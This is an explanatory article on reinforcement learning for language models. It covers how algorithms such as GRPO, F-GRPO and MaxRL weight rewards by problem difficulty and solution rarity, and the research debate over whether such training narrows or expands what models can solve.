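# Weighting rewards by difficulty and rarity in reinforcement learning for language models

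## What does it mean to weight a reward by difficulty or rarity?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve their models at mathematical reasoning, programming and operating software. In the simplest form, every success earns the same reward, so a correct answer to a simple arithmetic problem earns 1, and so does a correct answer to an olympiad problem that the model solves once in two hundred tries. Weighting a reward by difficulty or rarity means multiplying that 1, or the training signal computed from it, by a factor that grows as the success becomes harder or rarer for the model.

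### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and randomly samples the next token from those probabilities. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A complete output sampled from the policy is called a rollout. Different rollouts for the same question may reach different answers, or the same answer through different steps.

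*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, explains that a learned model scores the rollouts in preference tuning, while a program called a verifier, such as a unit test, scores them in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a deterministic function that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Verifiers differ in how reliably a reward of 1 indicates sound reasoning. A verifier that checks only the final answer to a math problem will sometimes reward a lucky guess. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) instead trains a model to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step, so only a complete proof earns the reward.

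### The advantage

Most algorithms in this field are policy-gradient methods. For each rollout, they compute the direction in which to change the parameters to make that rollout more likely, then multiply it by a signed number called the advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether the rollout becomes more or less likely, and its magnitude determines how strongly the rollout affects the update.

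A raw reward of 0 or 1 makes a poor advantage, because it carries no information about what the policy would normally have scored on that prompt. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trained a second network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It drops the second network and samples a group of rollouts for each prompt (64 in the original experiments), then compares each rollout with its own group:

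Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and Aᵢ its advantage, which every token in the rollout shares. With 0/1 rewards, a group of size G = 8 with one correct rollout has a mean reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, about −0.38. With seven correct, each correct rollout gets about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65.

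| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers follow the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size G when computing the standard deviation. Code that divides by G − 1 gives 2.47 and 0.35 instead. Either way, the lone success on the hard prompt gets seven times the weight of each success on the easy one, so GRPO already weights successes differently by difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation adds weight to both very easy and very hard prompts.

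In the bottom row of the table, all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's scores contribute nothing to the policy update at that step. When this happened, He and colleagues set the group aside and updated the model only once they had collected a full batch of rollouts with nonzero advantages.

### Clipping, the KL penalty and entropy

An advantage of +2.65 could move the policy a long way if nothing restrained it, particularly when the algorithm takes several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. The standard restraint is clipping, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced with PPO and which GRPO inherits. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once that ratio leaves the interval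 from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at probability 0.10 is no longer pushed up once it passes 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested this setting on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint.

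Clipping compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, so it does not stop a slow drift over thousands of steps. The KL penalty discourages this drift by subtracting from the objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. *DeepSeekMath* set the multiplier to 0.04. Since then, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) has left the penalty out, on the grounds that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful, while He and colleagues raised the multiplier from 0.02 to 0.10 because they found that this helped preserve success over many attempts.

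Entropy measures how undecided the policy is at a given token. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual formula, where π(v) is the probability of token v given everything before it and the sum runs over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Entropy often falls steeply during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, entropy collapse, in which probability concentrates on a small set of tokens and the policy seldom samples a new line of reasoning. This limits learning, because a policy can learn only from what it samples. Low entropy is not always a problem, since a policy that is certain and right also has it.

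### Measuring success over several attempts

Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, cannot show whether a policy has stopped solving problems that it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues adopted this measure from earlier work on code generation and used it to test Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

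If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that expression gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged over problems the quantity

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets that contain no correct answer. With one correct sample among eight, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 0.5, while the simpler expression with p = 1/8 gives only 0.41.

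At large k, pass@k can reveal abilities that barely affect pass@1. Suppose training doubles the chance of solving a problem from 0.005 to 0.01. Its pass@1 rises by only half a percentage point, but its pass@100 rises from 39% to 63%. Raising another problem's chance from 0.90 to 0.95 adds five points to pass@1 and practically nothing to pass@100. On a mathematics benchmark with short numerical answers, however, a model can also succeed at large k by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on school-level word problems that their base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, but at least once. They found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems.

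The same team compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at k = 128. This concentration of probability on outputs the model already favoured is commonly called sharpening. Whatever causes it, sharpening is the main reason for the interest in weights.

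### The prompt, the response and the single action

"Hard" and "rare" can describe three different objects, and a method that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

A prompt's difficulty can be measured by its solve rate p, the probability that the current policy answers it correctly. Chen and colleagues report that Codex passed the tests 90% of the time when asked to add one to every number in a list, 17% when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% when asked to reverse a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. Difficulty in this sense is relative to the policy, not to a human reader, and it changes during training. A prompt-level weight applies the same multiplier to all of a prompt's rollouts, including the incorrect ones. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) estimates p as the share of correct rollouts in the group and multiplies every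 advantage by (1 − p)^γ, where γ controls the strength of the weighting. With γ = 1, the advantages are multiplied by 0.875 if one of eight rollouts is correct, and by 0.125 if seven are.

A response can be rare even when the prompt is easy. Suppose a policy is asked to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and nearly always answers correctly. It might keep a running total in nineteen cases out of twenty, and in the twentieth pair off the numbers and multiply 50 by 101. A prompt-level weight is the same for both solutions, but a response-level weight differs between rollouts of one prompt and would be higher for the pairing solution. To weight proofs this way, He and colleagues rank the rollouts in a group by their probability under the policy and take away up to a quarter of the reward from the correct ones the policy was most likely to write. The ranking uses the probability of the exact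 text, so a "rare" proof may be a new argument or a familiar one in unusual wording.

The third object is a single step inside a rollout. An action-level weight is a multiplier set by the type or frequency of that step. In ordinary text the step is a token, such as the word "Alternatively" where a solution turns to a second approach. For an agent that operates a phone by looking at the screen and choosing the next action, most steps in most tasks are taps. *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) describes typing, scrolling and swiping as relatively rare in the data for such agents, and argues that training neglects them as a result. In GUI-Odyssey, a collection of tasks that span several apps, 65% of the test steps are taps, 11% typing and 9% scrolling, according to *HiconAgent* (2025). *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) reports 72% taps, 13% typing and under 2% scrolling for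 another dataset, CAGUI. An agent that tapped at every step would choose the right kind of action for nearly three quarters of the steps in CAGUI, but could never finish a task that required typing a search term.

Rarity at this level implies little about difficulty. Pressing the home button is easy, but it makes up only 0.03% of the steps in AMEX, another phone dataset in *HiconAgent*.

### The aim of weighting

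Each training step sums the gradient contributions from all the rollouts in a batch, and the policy's frequent behaviors supply most of the terms in that sum. Weighting changes each rollout's share to raise, or at least protect, the probability of successes that the policy seldom produces, so that the model still solves a hard problem when it has many attempts, or still types when a task calls for typing. Advocates want this with little or no drop in pass@1. Giving an example a weight of 2 has, on average, the same effect on the gradient as drawing it twice as often, which is why some methods change how training data is sampled instead of changing the reward. Leung and colleagues did this by filling each batch to a preset mix of action types.

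### Descent from class-imbalance methods

Weighting by difficulty or rarity is older than language models. A classifier that sees a thousand examples of one class for each example of another can reach a low average error while learning little about the scarce class. Two long-standing remedies are weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency and searching the data for hard examples to train on. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme version of the problem in computer vision. Its detector examined roughly 100,000 candidate locations in each image, only a few of which contained an object. The loss on each background location was small, but the sum of these losses was far larger than the loss on the objects.

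Inverse-frequency weights correct for how common a class is, and Lin and colleagues pointed out that they do not distinguish easy examples from hard ones. Their focal loss does:

FL(pₜ) = −(1 − pₜ)^γ log(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives the true class. The term −log(pₜ) is the cross-entropy loss, and the factor in front shrinks it as the model gives the true class a higher probability. With γ = 2, the value that worked best for them, an example at pₜ = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its loss, while one at 0.5 or below keeps at least a quarter. They also kept a weight similar to inverse frequency because the combination did slightly better, so their final formula weights rarity and difficulty separately.

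Plyusov and colleagues acknowledge taking their prompt-level weight from this formula, with the group's solve rate in place of pₜ. The transfer is imperfect. A detector's training data include the correct label for every example, so the detector learns the most from the hardest ones, but a verifier only scores what the policy wrote and doesn't supply a correct answer. If a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight responses contain only failures, and the advantages in those groups stay at zero under any weight.

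## Why does training drift toward common, easy outputs?

When a group contains both successes and failures, the update tends to push the policy toward outputs it already produces often. Researchers have traced this drift to several causes, which can all act in the same training run.

### Correct answers that the group misses

Suppose a policy solves a prompt half the time, and one success in ten uses an unusual method. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group will update the policy without containing that method at all. They call this event a tail miss, and its probability is

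(1 − t)^G − (p − t)^G − (1 − p)^G

where G is the group size, p is the solve rate, and t is the probability that a single rollout is a correct answer of the rare kind. The first term is the chance that none of the G rollouts is of that kind. The other two terms remove the cases in which such a group has no effect because its rewards are all equal: either every rollout is a common correct answer, or every rollout is wrong. With p = 0.5 and t = 0.05, the formula gives the following.

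| Group size G | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group lacks the rare answer | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Chance that all rewards are equal | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chance of a tail miss | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Half of all pairs produce no update, because both rollouts succeed or both fail. Groups of four or eight nearly always update the policy, but about two times in three they do so without including the rare method. Groups of 32 usually include it, but if the method is rarer, with t = 0.005, they still contain no example of it 85% of the time.

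A correct answer that the group misses does not simply stay where it was. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the sampled answers gain must come from somewhere. Plyusov and colleagues work this out for a simplified policy that picks one answer from a fixed list. Each answer has a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One training step changes the score of answer i by

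η pᵢ (Rᵢ − S)

where η sets the step size, pᵢ is the answer's probability, Rᵢ is its reward, and S is the sum of probability times reward over the answers in the group. An answer outside the group has Rᵢ = 0 even if it is correct. If wrong answers also earn 0, the rule treats an unsampled correct answer exactly like a wrong one of the same probability.

Suppose a policy gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.90, a rare correct answer 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.05, and the group contains only the common answer and the wrong one. With η = 1, the common answer gains about 0.012, and the other two lose 0.006 each. Accuracy rises from 0.950 to 0.956, but half of the common answer's gain comes from the rare correct answer, which falls to 0.044. On a harder prompt, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50 in the same order, the rare answer loses only 0.002 in the same step, because nearly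 all of the common answer's gain comes from the wrong one. The rare answer therefore loses most on prompts the policy already solves, which is why Plyusov and colleagues give those prompts less weight.

They also simulated many such steps, with 128,000 possible answers of which 10,000 were correct. Total accuracy rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes the probability ended up concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers. Only groups of 131,072, more than the number of possible answers, kept almost all of the correct answers at or above their starting probability throughout.

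Groups of that size take too much compute to use with a language model, but the same team varied the group size when training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how far the average log-probability per token fell during training for the correct solutions that were least likely under the model before training (the bottom 1%).

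| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Fall in log-probability of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Coverage (success over many attempts) is lowest at a group size of eight and partly recovers by 32. The rare solutions also lose the most probability at eight. Groups of two came within three points of the best pass@1 and still left pass@256 above the untrained model's, so accuracy can improve a lot without reducing coverage. This is a fairly weak test of the formula because it involves one model and five group sizes. The formula also cannot predict the group size at which coverage should be lowest, since p and t differ between prompts and change during training.

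Kim and Barke (2026) give more direct evidence in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, by changing which successes entered the group. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 500 problems that it solved about 2% of the time. Some runs used plain GRPO, and in others a copy of the model that was given part of a solution generated the rollouts. Plain GRPO improved faster at first, and for about 200 steps the model assigned increasing probability to its own training rollouts, but by step 500 its pass@k had fallen below the untrained model's. With the hinted rollouts, pass@k ended above the untrained model's, even when they reweighted the rollouts to cancel the hint's effect on the average update.

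### Rare successes that training passes over

A rare success can appear in the sampled group and be rewarded, yet still not become more likely. He and colleagues found this in Lean theorem proving, where they used GRPO to train a prover on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly raised the share proved within up to about 16 attempts, but the original model proved more when both models had hundreds of attempts per theorem.

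To find out why, He and colleagues returned to the proofs sampled for the first 800 training theorems and computed each proof's probability under the model before and after training. They ranked the proofs in each group from most to least probable under the original model. For each rank, they then calculated the share of correct proofs whose probability had risen, which they call the uplift rate. They counted rises instead of averaging their sizes because the raw ratios contained extreme outliers. The uplift rate was higher for proofs that were already probable, and the least probable correct proofs almost never became more probable. They call this pattern rank bias.

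In theory, the GRPO objective favours rare proofs. It multiplies each rollout's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and every correct proof in a group has the same advantage. A proof with a probability of one in ten has to gain two percentage points to reach the clipping limit of 1.2. A proof with a probability of one in a million has to gain only 0.2 in a million, and it adds just as much to the objective. An ideal maximiser would raise both, so He and colleagues conclude that the bias toward common proofs probably comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes.

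He and colleagues support their explanation that the optimiser causes the bias toward common proofs with evidence from taking several gradient steps on each batch. The first steps push the common proofs past the clipping limit, where they stop contributing, so the later steps work on the rare ones. Runs with two passes over each batch solved 8,008 of the training theorems, against 7,860 with one. But the two-pass runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of passes, although the team reports that the stronger penalty was not enough on its own. The explanation therefore relies on elimination, because the team observed the bias and showed that the objective does not require it, but did not compare different optimisers. Their main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, works against the bias whatever its source.

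### Common situations that set the habit

A third cause is present even in the exact average gradient, so larger groups would not remove it. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents that learn over a long series of tasks, isolates this cause in a very small example with two contexts and two actions. In context A, action 1 earns a reward of 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4. In context B, the rewards are reversed. A fraction ρ of training episodes come from A.

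The policy's two weights let its choice depend on the context, while its bias terms make action 1 more or less likely in both contexts. Every episode from A pushes the bias toward action 1, and every episode from B pushes it toward action 2. These pushes cancel when ρ = 0.5, and the policy slowly learns to use the context, but they don't cancel when ρ = 0.8.

Their equations give the rates of learning at the start of training, when the policy is equally likely to choose each action. With ρ = 0.8, the log-odds of the right action rise at a rate of 0.076 per unit of training time in context A and fall at a rate of 0.074 in context B. The bias alone accounts for 0.060 of each figure. In balanced training, the log-odds of the right action rise at a rate of only 0.001 in both contexts. The policy thus learns which action is usually right far faster than it learns to tell the contexts apart, so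 it comes to favor action 1 in B as well. This mistake lowers the average reward only slightly, from 0.60 for a perfect policy to 0.56 for one that always picks action 1.

In theory the policy eventually recovers, because the weights can grow without limit until they overcome the bias. In a simulation with ρ = 0.8, it had not recovered after 800,000 updates. With weight decay, a common penalty that pulls parameters toward zero, it may never recover. Policies trained with ρ at 0.7 or above settled on strongly favouring action 1 in both contexts, while those trained at 0.6 did almost as well as the balanced policy.

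The example shows that frequency alone can cause the drift, because neither action is harder than the other and the verifier (here, the reward table) makes no errors. It is a poor guide to how large the effect is in practice, since a language model has billions of parameters instead of four and can distinguish contexts far more easily.

### Losing whole problems

Because prompts share parameters, training on some problems can also worsen the policy's performance on others. Plyusov and colleagues tested for this by training a small model, with about 3 million parameters, to write out the shortest route through a maze. They accepted only one sequence of moves for each maze. Under plain GRPO, pass@k on 256 held-out mazes often dropped early in training and later recovered. Since each maze had a single correct answer, the drop cannot have come from one correct answer crowding out another, and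 the model must have lost the ability to find the route through some mazes.

The recovery was incomplete because extra attempts barely helped the model. After 20,000 steps with groups of eight, it solved 72.2% of the mazes in one attempt and 73.4% within 256 attempts, so if it failed a maze once, it would almost certainly keep failing it.

Mathematics problems that the policy solves only occasionally seem especially vulnerable to this drift. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorted 3,000 problems by how often untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved them. The "boundary" problems were those it solved in under 10% of attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Many groups of eight attempts at such a problem contain no success, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters.

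After GRPO training, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by 39 percentage points. Overall pass@256 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Zhou also reports 654 lost boundary problems, but a separate tally lists only 201 losses across all problems. These figures can't both be right as plain counts, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

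Zhou then tried protecting such problems. When the untrained model failed a training problem in all eight trial attempts, the method ignored the reward on that problem and kept the policy close to the untrained model. Pass@256 rose to 73.0%, and pass@1 to 29.0%. In a single run, just leaving those problems out of training raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.5%. Some of the damage therefore probably comes from the few updates that the hard problems produce, since leaving them out should not have helped if updates on easier problems caused all of it.

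### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Yue and colleagues found that the original model overtakes the trained one on pass@k at large k. The dispute that followed often conflates the claim that reinforcement learning adds no solutions the original model could not already produce with the claim that it removes some the model could produce. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim fairly well for models that developers have released, but supports the second only under some conditions.

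Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested the first claim by comparing 20 released models with their starting models, which already wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach". Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. It was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five held up after more sampling or a close reading. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, so this test should, if anything, have overstated the number of new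 abilities.

The result may depend on where training starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning applied directly to checkpoints from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model first learned to imitate worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. The paper proposes that imitation had already supplied the solutions, leaving little for reinforcement learning to discover. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since some models fall behind only after a few hundred.

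*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes another argument for new abilities. It argues that reinforcement learning builds long solutions that were absent before by improving small steps the model can already perform. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will complete the whole solution in about one attempt in a thousand. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed in about 35% of attempts. Someone looking at the steps would call this sharpening, but it might well look like a new ability to someone who tests whole problems with a hundred attempts each.

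The two sides can interpret the same results differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through training on school-level word problems. Its success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on a single attempt (pass@1) and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 attempts (pass@256). They call this sharpening because the original model could already solve nearly all the problems, but by the pass@k standard that Yue and colleagues used, it is a small expansion.

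Some advocates of expansion accept that standard training cannot reinforce outputs the model never samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about problems with no correct rollout, and concludes that training needs some outside structure before the model can learn anything new from rewards. The hints in Kim and Barke's experiment provided such structure.

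*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) is the most careful study of the second claim, that trained models lose existing abilities. A crossover is the point at which the untrained model overtakes the trained one. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so a visible crossing of two curves may be noise. Yang therefore required statistical evidence that the trained model led at some small k and trailed at some larger one. Of nine released models tested at the usual token limits, one narrowly met this standard, but it failed after a correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence. The curves cross visibly for all four, but in three cases the crossing could be chance.

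These failures do not rule out real losses. Yang calculates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss as shallow as the one seen in one model. The token limit also affects the results, because an answer cut off before the end counts as wrong. One 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no crossover at a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one at 32,000, because the untrained model, which writes longer answers, could then finish them.

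Yang then tested models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with a common training set. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models had real crossovers. They led by 8 and 11 percentage points at one attempt but trailed by 2 at 128. The results did not support a loss for either of two 7-billion-parameter models. In a separate controlled experiment, four models trained with GRPO from the same small mathematics model all fell behind it at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate solutions stayed ahead throughout.

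The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the original model could solve and the trained one never did, even though performance on hard problems improved on average. For example, the original model solved each of two problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model succeeded in 105 attempts at one problem and in none at the other.

Yang's explanation is that the original model's errors are distributed differently from problem to problem. If they are scattered over many wrong answers, the correct answer can be the most common output, and training will strengthen it. If they cluster on one wrong answer, training can strengthen that answer instead. On the lost problems, the trained model converged on a single wrong answer, often the one the original model had given most frequently.

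*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) places the narrowing at the start of a solution, where the policy chooses an approach, rather than in later steps. That does not seem to describe these problems, because the trained model still failed to solve most of them when Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long.

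## How do standard algorithms already weight easy and hard problems?

Like GRPO, other algorithms emphasize some prompts more than others without an explicit weight. When rewards are 0 or 1, this emphasis depends on the solve rate p, which makes it easy to compare algorithms that look quite different in code.

### Success mass and failure mass

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared more than twenty advantage formulas by splitting each update into two parts. Suppose an algorithm gives every correct rollout an advantage of a and every wrong one an advantage of −b. In a large group, a share p of the rollouts is correct, so the average update for the prompt is

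a·p × (average direction of the correct rollouts) − b·(1 − p) × (average direction of the wrong rollouts)

A rollout's direction is the parameter change that makes that rollout more likely. The success mass, a·p, is the total push toward correct rollouts, and the failure mass, b·(1 − p), is the total push away from wrong ones.

In GRPO, a lone success among eight rollouts has an advantage of 2.65, so the success mass is 2.65/8, or 0.33. The mass of the seven failures is also 0.33. The two masses are equal whenever an algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and then scales all the advantages by the same factor, because the advantages then sum to zero. In GRPO, both masses are √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that subtracts the mean but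 doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so both masses are p(1 − p).

REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm, uses the raw reward as the advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, its success mass is p and its failure mass is zero, because wrong rollouts have no effect. Decugis and colleagues list its failure mass as 1 − p, which would be right for rewards of +1 and −1.

### From mass to objective

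Mass measures how hard an algorithm pushes on a prompt. It does not show how much the algorithm favours an improvement on that prompt over the same improvement on another. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) supply the conversion in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. On average, the direction of the correct rollouts is the gradient of p divided by p. The direction of the wrong ones is the same gradient with its sign reversed, divided by 1 − p. Substituting these into the update gives

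average update = w(p) × gradient of p, where w(p) = success mass / p + failure mass / (1 − p)

The factor w(p) is the weight on each additional percentage point of solve rate for a prompt that the policy solves with probability p. If both masses equal m, w(p) simplifies to m / (p(1 − p)).

Dr. GRPO therefore has a weight of 1 at every solve rate, and so does plain REINFORCE, since p/p is 1. Subtracting the mean changes the masses and reduces the noise in the update without changing what the algorithm maximises. A clearer example is MC-GRPO, one of the methods that Decugis and colleagues list, which subtracts the group's median reward instead of the mean. If the policy solves a prompt less than half the time, the median is 0 and only the successes affect the update. If it solves the prompt more than half the time, the median is 1 and only the failures affect the update. In a large group, the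 conversion still gives a weight of 1 in both cases.

The weight is the slope of the objective an algorithm maximises, so integrating the weight gives the objective. A constant weight of 1 gives the average solve rate. GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht (2025) reach the same result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. This result for GRPO is exact only for very large groups with no KL penalty, and only for the first gradient step on a fresh batch, before clipping takes effect. GRPO code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves the objective back toward the average solve rate.

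Statisticians knew the arcsine transform long before GRPO. If someone estimates p from a fixed number of attempts, the sampling error is largest when p is near 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. After the transform, the error is about the same size for all values of p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this property makes training more stable.

### Objectives that favour hard prompts

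Some algorithms start from a different objective and derive the advantages from it. The simplest such objective is pass@k, whose slope with respect to the success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The second factor is the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail, so a success is weighted by the chance that the policy would otherwise have had none. Decugis and colleagues describe a method that gives a correct rollout an advantage of 1 if it is the only success among k rollouts, and gives every other rollout 0. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive a less noisy version that also uses the wrong rollouts.

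Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the case for the logarithm of p in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces an algorithm called MaxRL. Supervised classifiers usually learn by maximising the log-probability of the correct label, and the team proposes doing the same with the probability of a correct answer. The slope of log p is 1/p, and it has a useful expansion:

gradient of log p = gradient of pass@1 + ½ gradient of pass@2 + ⅓ gradient of pass@3 + …

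Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. To get more of them, MaxRL sums the directions of the correct rollouts and divides by the number of successes, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of rollouts. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, with G rollouts, the average result is exactly the sum of the first G terms. Their practical version also subtracts the group mean and skips groups without a success, which leaves G − 1 terms. Its advantage is

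Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / mean of the group's rewards

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 in GRPO, and each failure gets −1. If seven succeed, each success gets 0.14. If the sum stops after T terms, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, which approaches 1/p as T grows. Sampling more rollouts therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to graded rewards by replacing pass@k with the best score among k attempts.

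Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) make the emphasis adjustable in *SoftmaxGRPO*. Their advantage is

Aᵢ = G × exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ) − 1

where the sum runs over the group and τ is a temperature. In a large group the weight is (e^(1/τ) − 1) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/τ)), the slope of log(1 − p + p·e^(1/τ)). A high temperature makes the weight nearly constant, as in REINFORCE. As the temperature approaches zero, the weight becomes exactly that of MaxRL with G − 1 terms.

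Suppose the solve rates of three prompts each rise by ten percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9. These gains count equally towards the average solve rate. GRPO's arcsine objective rises by 0.28, 0.20 and 0.28 respectively, and the log-likelihood by 0.69, 0.18 and 0.12.

### Weight and mass side by side

The table gives each quantity at solve rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, assuming large groups and a baseline that makes the two masses equal. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because a different learning rate would rescale the whole row. F-GRPO is the prompt-level weighting of Plyusov and colleagues.

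| Method | Weight on an improvement in solve rate | Gradient mass (successes or failures) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a mean baseline, Dr. GRPO | 1: **1, 1, 1** | p(1 − p): **0.09, 0.25, 0.09** |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)): **3.3, 2.0, 3.3** | √(p(1 − p)): **0.30, 0.50, 0.30** |
| F-GRPO, γ = 1 | √((1 − p)/p): **3.0, 1.0, 0.33** | (1 − p)√(p(1 − p)): **0.27, 0.25, 0.03** |
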